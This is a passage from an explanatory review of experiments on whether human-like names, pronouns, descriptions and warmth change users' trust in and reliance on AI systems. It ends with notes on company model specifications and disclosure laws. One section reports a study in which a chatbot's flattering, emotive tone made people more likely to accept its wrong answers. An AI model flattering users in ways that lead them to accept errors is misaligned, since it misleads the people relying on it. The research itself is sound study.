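The last two rows use standardized scores, where 0 is the average for all participants. Iris scored higher than the unnamed self-driving car when the researchers combined these two measures, but only calmness differed significantly when they compared each measure separately. The experiment was too small to rule out a difference in reported trust. If the true gap were as large as the one in the table, a study of this size would detect it only about a third of the time.

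Calmness may also be a poor measure of trust. People reported trusting the self-driving car far more than the ordinary one, yet they were no calmer when it crashed. A recorded voice might soothe people whether or not they trust the car. The share of time people spent looking away from the simulator is closer to a measure of reliance, and it was nearly the same for both self-driving cars, at 2.8 percent for the unnamed one and 2.7 percent for Iris. But people looked away so little that there was little room for a difference.

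Waytz and colleagues argue that people trusted the cars more because they saw more of a mind in them, and their statistical analysis fits this account. However, the analysis included the ordinary car, and a car that steers itself is better at sensing and anticipating than one that doesn't. So some of the "mind" people saw may have been the car's actual abilities.

Even if people did trust Iris more, the voice that came with the name and the word "she" may have been the entire reason. However, a voice alone didn't detectably raise trustworthiness ratings for the chatbot that Cohn and colleagues tested.

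Participants also blamed the self-driving car named Iris less for the crash than they blamed the unnamed one. The other driver had caused the crash, so the lower blame isn't evidence that they were too forgiving.

### Labels that change expectations

Other experiments kept the system the same and changed only a few words. The changes affected people's judgments, but more human-like wording did not consistently produce more trust.

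Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, had 140 people plan a trip from Montreal by typing to a travel bot. Some participants first read that the bot resembled a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant, while others read no description. The bot was really one of five hired customer-support workers, who didn't know how the researchers had described it.

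People who had read one of the two less competent descriptions found the bot more usable afterward. They were also more willing to keep using it, averaging 4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.42 for people who had read about the executive or the professional. A second study, with 120 people, tested five descriptions of increasing competence, from toddler to trained professional. The toddler description did best, and the other four did not differ significantly from one another.

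Khadpe and colleagues suggest that users judge the bot against what its description led them to expect. Users are impressed when a "toddler" can compare hotel packages and disappointed when a "professional" can't answer a question about checked luggage. The preference reversed among 80 other people who read a description without using the bot. Their interest in trying it averaged 2.95 for the competent descriptions and 1.50 for the others. A description that attracts new users can therefore make them less satisfied once they use the bot.

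Warmth had a different effect. People who had read one of the warmer descriptions, the toddler or the professional, were more willing to cooperate with the bot and had longer conversations with it, but they were not significantly more willing to keep using it.

All these descriptions compared the bot to a person, so the experiments tested the effect of describing it as different kinds of people, not of describing it as a person rather than a machine. They also didn't measure trust.

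Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) asked about trust in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* In their first study, 397 people each rated one of ten terms for a decision-making system, such as "robot" or "decision support system". The ratings covered how human-like the system was, including whether it had intentions, beliefs and emotions. In the second study, 622 people read about a worker called Chris. In one version, a system evaluated his performance from recordings of customer calls. In the other, it told him which machine part to check. Within each version, the researchers changed only the term for the system or replaced the system with "a manager".

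| Term | Human-likeness (1 to 5) | Trust in its evaluation of Chris (1 to 7) | Trust in its assignment of work (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.39 | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 1.97 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 1.93 | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Robot | 1.90 | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 1.82 | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 1.76 | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| A manager | not rated | 4.61 | 5.38 |

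"Artificial intelligence" was the most human-like term, but people trusted it least to evaluate Chris. They trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" 1.19 points more, although people in the first study had rated such a model as less capable in general. For assigning work, they trusted "artificial intelligence" more than the statistical model, but only by 0.34 points, which could be due to chance.

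The task made a bigger difference than the term. People trusted "artificial intelligence" about two and a half points more to assign work than to evaluate it. The first study found no significant effect of the term when people judged whether the system would do better than a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suggest that comparing a system with a human may lead people to think of any system simply as "not a human".

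The choice of term can still change what researchers conclude. An earlier study found no significant difference between trust in a manager and trust in an "algorithm" that assigned work. Langer and colleagues also found no significant difference when the system was called a "robot" or "computer program", but people trusted it significantly less than a manager when it was called any of the other four terms, including "algorithm". Studies that use different terms may therefore disagree even if people feel the same way about the underlying technology.

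### Descriptions that suggest a mind

A more direct test is to describe the same system once as if it thinks or acts like a person and once in plainer terms. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, did this with 16 invented products and 954 participants. They used four kinds of human-like wording:

| Kind of wording | What the system does or has |
|---|---|
| Thinking | It knows, believes or decides |
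| Acting independently | It collects, monitors or chooses |
| Biology | It has neurons or a neural network |
| Communicating | Users ask it things and it tells them things |

Participants saw the products in pairs, such as two personal assistants or two drones. In each pair, the researchers randomly gave one product a human-like description and the other a plain one. Participants then said which product they would be more likely to trust, which would give its users better output, or both.

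People chose the product with the human-like description about 51 percent of the time, whichever question they answered. With nearly 5,000 choices for each question, a general preference of even a few percentage points would probably have shown up.

The average could hide effects that differ between products. In the first round, people favored human-like descriptions of personal assistants and recommendation systems, but plain descriptions of drones. For the second round, the researchers recruited new participants and swapped the kinds of wording between products. People again favored the human-like descriptions of personal assistants, although the wording now emphasized independent action rather than thinking. They did not favor plain descriptions of drones.

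This suggests that the product may matter more than the kind of human-like wording, but the evidence isn't strong. Across both rounds, five of the researchers' 32 tests on product pairs gave significant results, and one or two would be expected by chance alone.

The differences between groups of people are weaker still. Gender, education, socioeconomic status and computer knowledge had no significant relationship with people's choices. Age had a significant relationship in one of the two rounds, and only when people said which product they would trust for themselves. That is one significant result out of 20, the number expected by chance. The age pattern is also odd, because people aged 61 to 65 strongly preferred human-like descriptions while people over 65 strongly preferred plain ones. These groups had only 26 and 37 members.

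The design had weaknesses that could have hidden an effect. Participants had to choose a product even if they trusted neither, and many described their choice as the lesser of two evils. One said they would rather trust AI to transport goods than to transport people.

Some of the plain descriptions also removed the term "artificial intelligence". The plain version of an assistant called Cameron replaced it with "automatic pattern matching", and one participant trusted this more with their data "than any AI". The term seems to have put some people off in the evaluation of Chris, so removing it could have offset any trust that the plain version lost by dropping the human-like verbs. Both versions kept the name Cameron, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a human name.

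A single adjective can also suggest human qualities. Some philosophers argue that people should call machines "reliable" rather than "trustworthy", because trust implies that the other party has goodwill. Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI before judging three driving scenarios. The label did not significantly affect how much people blamed the AI, how accountable they held it, or how confident they felt about driving with it.

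The "trustworthy" group agreed more that driving AI cares about people's well-being, but this may have come from the guidelines, which said that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms. The group also thought driving AI would be easier to learn to use, but that result was statistically weaker. It only just reached significance and was one of eight such comparisons. The label had no significant effect on ratings of the AI's competence or on trust that it would act in the user's best interest. So people can see a system as more caring without trusting it more. This fits Colombatto and colleagues' finding that people who attributed more feelings to ChatGPT didn't take more of its advice.

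### Longer texts and views of AI

Changing a few words may not be enough to change anyone's mind. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* tested seven to eight pages of text, taken from published articles about either large language models or recommendation systems. The researchers edited the articles into two versions with the same content. They wrote that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do" in one version, and that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them" in the other. They called recommendation systems "smart engines" in one version and "complex sets of algorithms" in the other.

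The analysis included 815 Americans, who answered questions before and after reading. The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. None were about trust in a particular system.

When the researchers analyzed the two technologies together, they found moderate evidence that the human-like wording had no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes (Bayes factors from 3.8 to 9.2). The result for the remaining outcome, on whether AI will teach as well as human teachers, was inconclusive.

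Readers of the plain articles didn't shift more responsibility from the AI to its developers than other readers did, even though those articles often mentioned the people behind a system, for example by saying that companies use recommendation systems to influence what customers buy. Critics of human-like wording argue that it hides these people.

Another 97 participants read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, to check that reading could change views at all. Their average opinion of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favor of a change. Their confidence in safety testing also fell, by 0.32 points, with a Bayes factor of about 37. The researchers conclude that the content of a text may matter more than its style.

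But the evidence against an effect of style depends on expecting any effect to be fairly large. For questions with five-point scales, the researchers assumed that any effect would have about an even chance of being larger than a third of a point. A third of a point is close to the size of the changes after the articles on catastrophic risk, and it seems too much to expect from changing only the verbs.

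The researchers also looked at the two technologies separately and tried assuming an effect half as large. Under the original assumption, 17 of the 26 comparisons gave at least moderate evidence of no effect, but only 5 did when the assumed effect was halved. No comparison gave moderate evidence for an effect under either assumption. The experiment therefore makes a large immediate effect unlikely, but it can't rule out a small one or one that builds up over years of reading about AI.

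### Whether readers adopt human-like wording

The same experiment tested whether reading human-like descriptions leads people to describe chatbots in human-like terms. Before and after reading, participants described a picture of a person talking with a chatbot. A language model counted the phrases that described the chatbot as having human abilities or acting on its own, such as "the chatbot wants to help".

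The two versions of the articles had very similar effects on the writing of people who read about language models. The Bayes factor for "no difference" was about 18, which is strong evidence. The result was inconclusive for people who read about recommendation systems. Combining the two groups gave a Bayes factor of 2.893 for "no difference", which the researchers correctly call weak evidence.

People who read about catastrophic risks used more human-like phrases afterward. The researchers call the evidence for this strong, but they report a Bayes factor of only 2.671, and their appendix lists anything from one third to 3 as inconclusive or weak. The appendix tables leave out the writing task, so readers can't use them to check whether the number or the word "strong" is the mistake. The pictures before and after reading were also different, and the second may itself have prompted more human-like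 phrases.

These results suggest that people don't readily adopt an article's way of describing AI. They are compatible with experiments in which people copied a computer's words, because copying a partner's words helps the partner understand, and copying an article's verbs has no such benefit. The task also provides little evidence about the use of "she", because participants were describing an unfamiliar chatbot in a picture and the researchers mainly counted verbs.

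### Why the results differ

The clearest difference is between words alone and words combined with other cues. Iris, a car with a human voice as well as a name, was the only system in these experiments that made people measurably calmer. No experiment here compared a car with only a name to one with only a voice, so the name's contribution is unknown.

The effect also depends on whether people use the system or only read about it. Descriptions of the travel bot as competent attracted people who hadn't used it and disappointed people who had. Inie, Langer, Dorsch and their colleagues studied only first impressions, which may not last. If a speaker keeps giving its new owner the wrong train times, a warm description on the box is unlikely to preserve their trust for long.

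Familiarity could also explain some of the disagreement. When people know little about a system, they judge it mostly by its name. "Sophisticated statistical model" was the least familiar of the ten terms that Langer and colleagues tested, and it produced the largest gain in trust over "artificial intelligence". By contrast, 89 percent of the participants who read the long articles had already used a chatbot, so they probably had opinions that changing a few verbs couldn't shift. But the products that Inie and colleagues invented were also unfamiliar, and human-like wording still made no overall difference. People may have judged those products by what they already thought of AI in general.

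The outcomes differ even more. Wanting to use a bot, staying calm in a crash, believing that AI cares and trusting a system are different things, and an effect on one doesn't imply an effect on another. Of the experiments that asked directly about trust, the one with Iris found no significant gain, the one with invented products found no general preference, and in the one where a system judged Chris, the most human-like term scored worst. None of them shows that human-like words by themselves generally make people say they trust a system more. They also didn't test overreliance, because none gave people a mix of right and wrong advice.

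### Assigned words and chosen words

Maria chose "she" herself. Assigning words at random lets researchers measure a word's effects, but it removes the information in a person's own choice of word.

Suppose 50 of 100 users tend to trust their assistant and follow 80 percent of its advice. The other 50 are more skeptical and follow 50 percent. Forty of the trusting users call the assistant "she", but only 10 of the skeptics do, and the word has no effect on how much advice anyone follows. The invented figures below compare the results when users choose their own word with the results when a researcher assigns the words at random. With random assignment, each group contains 25 trusting users and 25 skeptics.

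| Who decides the word | Advice followed by people who say "she" | Advice followed by people who say "it" |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 74% | 56% |
| The researcher | 65% | 65% |

An experiment with these users would correctly show that the word has no effect, but the word could still help identify users who follow more advice.

Even if a description on a website made customers trust an assistant more, Maria's own words might not have the same effect on her. A company that describes its travel bot as a trained professional is making a claim about how well the bot works, and customers may reasonably take that into account, but Maria learns nothing new about her assistant by calling it "she".

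However, a user's own words might affect her in ways that a stranger's would not. She may call the assistant "she" several times a day for years, while participants in these experiments saw the assigned words for less than an hour. Speaking of the assistant as a person might also lead her to think of it as one, because people sometimes form opinions partly by noticing what they say. Experiments in which people only read the words can't test either possibility.

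A better experiment would ask one group to call an assistant "she" for several weeks, ask another to call it "it", and let a third use whatever word they liked. The assistant would give everyone the same advice. If reliance differed more between the "she" and "it" speakers in the third group than between the first two groups, the extra difference would probably come from the kind of people who choose each word.

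## Whether human-like framing makes errors harder to notice

Human-like names and descriptions don't reliably make people say they trust a system more. They could still make people less careful with its answers, which is what would harm users. To test this, researchers have to give people some bad answers and see which they accept. Even then, a person who rejects more bad answers may simply be rejecting more answers of every kind.

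### Noticing errors and being suspicious

In the earlier invented example, Tom rejected more of the assistant's wrong answers than Maria did, but also more of its right ones. Psychologists use a measure called sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), to separate the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say no:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the share of wrong answers a person rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers they reject. The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1, and 16 percent becomes about −1. Someone who rejects right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0, whether they reject nearly everything or nearly nothing.

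| User | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 30% | 5% | 1.1 |
| Tom | 80% | 40% | 1.1 |
| Lena | 90% | 5% | 2.9 |

Maria and Tom are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Tom catches more mistakes only because he is more suspicious of everything the assistant tells him.

Human-like framing could therefore do harm in two ways. It could make Tom accept more answers, both good and bad, as Maria does, without making him worse at noticing errors. Or it could make Lena as poor at noticing errors as Maria, so that she accepts as many good answers as before but no longer spots most of the bad ones.

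### Videos about machines, tools and companions

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) showed people either no video or one of three videos about language models, each under five minutes long. The videos shared a narrator and much of their script. In the machine video, the narrator explained how a model predicts the next word. The tool video covered uses and tips. In the companion video, the narrator compared talking to a model with talking to a close friend "who truly cares about you".

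In the first study, in November 2024, 470 Americans who knew little about AI rated language models on 40 mental capacities from 1 to 7. The companion group rated the models higher than the other groups did on cognitive capacities such as remembering and reasoning (5.00 against 4.47) and on emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62). The overall difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities mentioned in the companion video, so participants were not just repeating what the video said. Yet the companion group reported the least trust in the models' output, averaging 4.31 out of 7, against 4.77 for the tool group.

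The second study, nine months later, tested reliance. Its 604 participants used language models no more than about twice a week. Each answered eight hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictitious system whose replies the researchers had prepared with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Half of Theta's answers were right and half were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones also contained contradictions. One reply about the sunken city of Port Royal, for instance, included the claims that the government bans all diving there and that licensed companies take divers to see it.

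The companion video again led people to attribute more mental capacities to language models, but the videos did not significantly change how often people agreed with Theta. Agreement was 76.6 percent in the companion group, 75.8 percent with no video, 75.1 percent in the machine group and 74.4 percent in the tool group.

The machine group did, however, distinguish more sharply between contradictory and consistent answers. They agreed with 57.05 percent of the contradictory ones and 87.26 percent of the consistent ones, while the figures for the whole sample were 62.33 and 85.15 percent. Counting disagreement with a contradictory answer as a hit, and disagreement with a consistent one as a false alarm, gives:

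Machine group: d′ = z(0.4295) − z(0.1274) ≈ −0.18 + 1.14 = 0.96

Whole sample: d′ = z(0.3767) − z(0.1485) ≈ −0.31 + 1.04 = 0.73

General suspicion can't explain this difference, because the machine group rejected slightly *fewer* consistent answers than the sample as a whole.

The whole sample includes the machine group, so the comparison understates the gap between that group and the others. If the overall figures weight the four groups equally, the other three rejected about 36 percent of contradictory answers and 16 percent of consistent ones, for a d′ of about 0.65. Each participant saw four contradictory answers, and for every three or four people, the machine group rejected roughly one more of these answers than the other groups did.

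These values of d′ are approximate because they are based on percentages estimated by a statistical model, not raw counts. When Theta was right, agreeing with it was the same as being correct, so the two rates should match, but the paper gives 70.70 percent for agreement and 67.17 percent for correctness, estimated with two different models.

### Whether the companion video did any harm

Chen and colleagues' published coefficients suggest that the machine video helped people notice contradictions, not that the human-like framing in the companion video made them less attentive. Among people who saw no video, a contradiction cut the odds of agreeing with Theta by a factor of about 2.9. In the machine group, the factor was about 5.2. The tool and companion groups together averaged about 3.1, close to the no-video figure.

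The machine video may also have made people more cautious by teaching them how language models work. Its narrator explained that a model picks each word from several probable ones and can therefore give different responses to the same question. Learning this gives people a reason to read closely, whatever they believe about whether machines have minds. A video that gave the same lesson but called the model a companion might have had the same effect. The tool video also presented language models as non-human, but Chen and colleagues report greater caution only in the machine group.

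### Contradictions and mistakes

Half of Theta's self-contradictory answers had the right conclusion, so participants who rejected one were as likely to reject a right conclusion as a wrong one. Participants were correct about 45 percent of the time whether or not the answer contradicted itself.

If a hit means rejecting an answer that is actually wrong, d′ changes substantially, to about −0.3. Participants rejected about 20 percent of wrong answers and 29 percent of right ones, so they were slightly worse than chance at spotting errors, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have started with mistaken beliefs about these topics. Their paper does not report this comparison separately for each video, so it is unclear whether the machine group's better detection of contradictions helped it reject wrong answers.

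Agreement is also an imperfect sign that someone failed to notice a problem. When Theta's answers were contradictory, participants spent 77 seconds on the question, compared with 57 for consistent answers, and felt less confident. They also wrote a follow-up question 43 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for consistent answers. Many people who agreed with a contradictory answer had probably noticed a problem but had no better information, which they could have looked up outside an experiment.

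### Beliefs about the model's mind

In an exploratory analysis in their appendix, Chen and colleagues examined whether people who attribute more mental capacities to language models also rely on them more. For each additional point participants gave for cognitive capacities, their odds of agreeing with Theta were about 18 percent higher (a coefficient of 0.163). That is the difference between agreeing 75 percent of the time and agreeing about 78 percent of the time. Ratings of emotional capacities had no detectable relationship with agreement.

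The result for cognitive capacities matches what Colombatto and colleagues found for intelligence. They also found that people who credited ChatGPT with more feelings followed less of its advice. The result for emotional capacities is harder to compare with that finding, because the five "emotional" items in Chen and colleagues' second study were free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness, none of which is an emotion.

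The order of events is also uncertain, because some participants rated language models only after using Theta, and those who found its answers convincing might have rated models as more intelligent for that reason. Using Theta seems to have changed some people's beliefs. In the companion group, participants who rated models after the questions gave an average of 5.41 for cognitive capacities, compared with 5.83 among those who rated them beforehand.

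Even if these beliefs do cause reliance, the companion video's effect on reliance would be hard to detect. In the first study, the video raised cognitive ratings by about half a point. With a coefficient of 0.163, that would raise agreement by only one or two percentage points, which an experiment with about 150 people per group could easily miss. Finding no overall difference between the videos is therefore weak evidence against a small effect.

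### A warm chatbot that gives wrong answers

Yazan and colleagues changed a chatbot's tone instead of its description. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country is second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. For each person, the chatbot's first answer was right on three questions and wrong on the other three. About half the participants saw neutral answers. The rest saw the same answers rewritten with emotional words, emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to keep talking. Everyone could also search the web or use another chatbot.

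Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people accepted the chatbot's wrong answers, a difference of 0.72 in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from an increase of less than a tenth in the odds to nearly a quadrupling.

Warmth increased agreement with right answers (0.66 in log-odds, p = 0.057) almost as much as with wrong ones. Yazan and colleagues emphasize the wrong answers because only that effect was statistically significant (p = 0.030). But the two estimates differ by less than a fifth of either one's standard error, so the experiment provides no evidence that warmth increases agreement mainly with wrong answers.

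The figures below are rough percentages, calculated from the published coefficients, for a participant who was average on the model's other measures and whose first answer from the chatbot was wrong.

| Chatbot | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 75% | 35% | 1.05 |
| Warm | 85% | 53% | 0.98 |

Warmth seems to make people less suspicious in general while barely changing how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. It would make Tom, but not Lena, more like Maria.

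As with Maria and Tom, the harm depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If these rates held for a chatbot that gets half of 100 questions right, warmth would lead a typical user to accept about 5 more right answers and 9 more wrong ones. If the chatbot got 95 right, the user would accept about 10 more right answers and 1 more wrong one.

Warmth also had no significant effect on participants' accuracy, even on the questions the chatbot got wrong. People could accept more of the chatbot's wrong answers without an equal drop in accuracy because each question had four options, and some people swayed by the warm chatbot would otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer.

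The contrast in tone was fairly mild, since participants rated even the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.66. The analysis also adjusted for participants' trust in chatbots and for how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. The researchers measured both after participants had seen the chatbot's answers. If warmth affected either measure, adjusting for that measure could have made the estimated effect of warmth too large or too small.

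### Who checked the answers

Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record which websites their participants opened. Of the 199 people, 82 consulted a source other than AI on all six questions, 63 never did, and the other 54 checked some answers but not others. People were about as likely to check when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right, so checking seems to be more of a personal habit than a response to a suspicious answer.

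Warmth had no significant effect on checking, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable one. Trust in chatbots predicted checking much better. People who reported more trust were less likely to consult other sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. Yazan and colleagues treat this as trust people already had before the study, but they measured it at the end, so catching the chatbot in three mistakes might have lowered the trust someone reported.

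People who opened more websites to check answers were no more accurate, possibly because the researchers had picked questions on which online sources conflict. People who tended to consult other AI sources were more accurate. People more familiar with terms such as "hallucination" (a chatbot's confident invention of false information) did better when the chatbot was wrong, although they were not detectably more likely to check its answers.

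### Trust after repeated mistakes

People often use the same assistant for years, so how they respond to repeated mistakes may matter more than how they respond to the first one. In *Almost Human*, De Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) ran three experiments in which a computer, an avatar or a human gave participants advice that gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more human-like advisers fell less as the advice got worse, especially when participants were more uncertain. De Visser and colleagues call this trust resilience.

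Resilient trust could lead to overreliance, because people should lose trust in an adviser that keeps getting worse. But it doesn't show that they failed to notice the errors. They might have noticed every one and been more forgiving. If the errors were a brief lapse, forgiveness would be better, since a user who gave up on the adviser would miss its good advice later.

When the advisers also behaved in human-like ways to repair trust, the differences between them largely disappeared. An adviser's behavior after a mistake may therefore matter more than how human it looks.

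A later study, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, cast doubt on the effect. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024) tried to replicate the earlier work with 60 people who guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. Participants guessed alone, saw a recommendation, rated their trust and then made a final choice. The recommendations came from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, and their accuracy fell from 100 percent to zero. Trust declined differently for the four advisers, but Hapsari and colleagues found little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. Each participant dealt with all four, so a bad experience with one may have made them warier of the rest.

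*Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust* reports a similar result for an industrial robot described in either human-like or technical terms. After the robot failed, average trust dropped from about 85 to 64, and the description made no significant difference. The experiment had only about 50 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

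Human-like features may help people anticipate errors if those features carry useful information. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* discusses an earlier experiment with a partly self-driving vehicle, in which a cartoon character shrugged when the system was uncertain. People who saw the character responded faster and matched their trust more closely to the system's reliability. The paper argues that the shrug helped because it showed people when to expect an error, and that any other clear signal would have worked too. On this view, a friendly face that looks the same whether an answer is good or bad does not help users anticipate errors.

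### Misinformation from a similar voice

In one experiment, a more appealing assistant seemed to make people less likely to accept false information, although it might also have the opposite effect. Snyder, Mendu and colleagues (2023), in *Busting the one-voice-fits-all myth*, had 401 people listen to a voice assistant that gave them misinformation about COVID-19. The pitch, speed and volume of its voice made it sound extroverted or introverted. Some participants chose a voice, and some received one at random. Others also received a random voice but believed that the researchers had matched it to their personality.

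Snyder led a study at the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT) in which 108 of the participants were unvaccinated. After hearing the misinformation, 41 of them said they would get vaccinated, according to NJIT's *Voice Assistants 'Like Us' Affect How Users Process Misinformation, Study Suggests*. Of those 41, 25 had heard an assistant with a personality like their own. The researchers had expected people to be more likely to believe an assistant similar to themselves. They suggest that similarity instead made people listen more carefully and notice that the assistant was trying to persuade them.

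The sample is too small to support much. If half of the 108 unvaccinated people had a similar assistant, then 46 percent of them changed their minds, compared with 30 percent of the others, and a gap of that size between groups of 54 could plausibly be chance. Saying that one will get vaccinated is also an indirect sign of having spotted a false claim. A person might believe everything the assistant told them and still change their mind because the questions made them think about COVID-19. The researchers want the finding replicated before anyone applies it.

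A thesis, *Do not fear your robot overlords*, tested the effect of false information more directly. In two experiments, participants watched a video of a crime and then read a misleading witness statement, supposedly prepared by a robot. The robot looked human, mechanical or somewhere in between. Its appearance did not affect how much the statement misled people, even when the researchers drew attention to how much participants trusted the robot. People may dislike or distrust a source and still absorb what it tells them, so how warmly users feel toward an assistant could be a poor guide to whether they accept its errors.

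### What participants themselves called the system

None of these experiments compared participants who personified the system with participants who didn't. So even the clearest result, that people agree more with a warm chatbot, doesn't show that people who call a chatbot "she" accept more mistakes than people who call it "it", or that Maria accepts more mistakes because of the pronoun she uses.

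Yazan and colleagues collected material that could help answer the second question. At the end of their experiment, every participant had to explain in writing how they decided whether to trust the chatbot. The researchers also know which wrong answers each person accepted, so they could compare people's wording with their mistakes. The comparison would be limited because a text-based chatbot with no name gives people little reason to call it "she".

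Two of the published comments also suggest that a user's choice of pronoun may not show whether the chatbot's manner affected their trust. Both participants called the chatbot "it". One complained that it was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor", while the other wrote that its enthusiasm, along with the information it gave, "made me trust it".

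## What happens when assistants remind or correct users

Nobody has shown that calling her assistant "she" leads Maria to accept more of its mistakes, but its developers still have to decide how it should respond to the word. Suppose Maria types, "I told Tom my assistant is great and she'd know. When does the last train leave?" The table gives five ways the assistant could respond, with invented replies.

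| Response | Sample reply |
|---|---|
| Say nothing about the word | "The last train leaves at 11:40." |
| Use neutral wording without comment | "You can tell Tom it found one at 11:40." |
| Answer only when asked | "The last train leaves at 11:40." If Maria later asks whether the assistant is a woman: "No, I'm an AI system." |
| Give a scheduled reminder | The train time and then, after three hours of conversation: "You're talking to an AI, not a person." |
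| Correct the word | "The last train leaves at 11:40. I'm a computer program, so 'it' would be more accurate than 'she'." |

Scheduled reminders appear at set times whatever words users choose, so Tom would get the same ones even though he calls the assistant "it". Neutral wording from the assistant works only if users adopt it. People copy a computer's words when they name pictures with it, but those who read long articles describing chatbots in human-like terms showed little sign of adopting those terms.

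An assistant also has few chances to correct a pronoun, because users normally call it "you". They say "my friend" to it more often, but that phrase is harder to correct because it has no obvious substitute, unlike "she", which can always be replaced with "it". "My friend" may also describe what the assistant does for Maria, such as keeping her company in the evening. A reply like "I'm an AI, so I can't be your friend" would correct her account of her own life as well as her wording.

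### What companies want their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants the models behind its products to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) does the same for Claude, and relies mostly on Claude's judgment instead of fixed rules.

*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes one of Anthropic's firmer instructions, that Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even while playing a different AI character. The word "sincerely" allows for fiction. If a user writes a story in which Claude plays a ship's captain, and another character asks the captain whether he is human, the user isn't really asking. Maria isn't asking either when she calls Claude "she", so this instruction doesn't require Claude to comment.

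Anthropic calls Claude "it". The company says it uses the word "in a special sense" for a new kind of entity, and that Claude may come to prefer something else, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic's uncertainty about whether Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status". Anthropic's use of "it" therefore doesn't imply that Claude has no mind. If Claude told Maria to say "it" because Claude was only a program, Claude would sound more certain than Anthropic does.

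Such documents describe what a company intends, so they can't show how often a model comments on a user's wording. Answering only when asked may do little to change that wording, since reviewers still mostly wrote "she" for Alexa even though it denied having a gender.

### Laws that require reminders

Lawmakers in New York, California and China have chosen scheduled reminders, at least for chatbots that act as companions. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires companies to tell users of any age, in speech or writing, that they are not communicating with a human. Companies must give this notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues, though the opening notice is required only once a day.

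The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to state that a companion chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version would have required reminders for every user. Trade groups including TechNet opposed that version.

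Most adults who open a companion app know it's an AI, so the final law may never require companies to notify them. But the law includes no instructions for applying the reasonable-person test. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) suggests that companies may want to notify everyone, because users can sue.

California has since passed a replacement for the rules on minors. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, with OpenAI's support. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies to tell children they are dealing with AI and to repeat the notice "periodically" during long interactions, but it sets no interval. Companies that don't determine users' ages must give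 everyone these protections.

China's rules contain three separate duties, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Companies must tell all users that they are interacting with AI. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the company must use a pop-up or similar notice to remind them that AI generated the content. It must also remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use.

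In the full translation of China's rules on AI companions, the two-hour reminder applies to all users, and Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes it the same way. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) instead describes it as a measure for users who show signs of dependence.

| Rule | Who gets a notice | When | Status in early December 2026 |
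|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | All users | At the start (at most once a day) and at least every three hours | In force since November 5, 2025 |
| California's SB 243, general rule | Users of any chatbot that would mislead a reasonable person | No set interval | In force since January 2026 |
| California's SB 243, rule for minors | Users the company knows are minors | At least every three hours | In force, but SB 1119 deletes it |
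| California's SB 1119 | Users under 18 | "Periodically" during long interactions | Signed; applies from July 1, 2027 |
| China's interim measures | All users, with an extra notice for those who seem dependent | Every two hours for the reminder about time | In force since July 15, 2026 |

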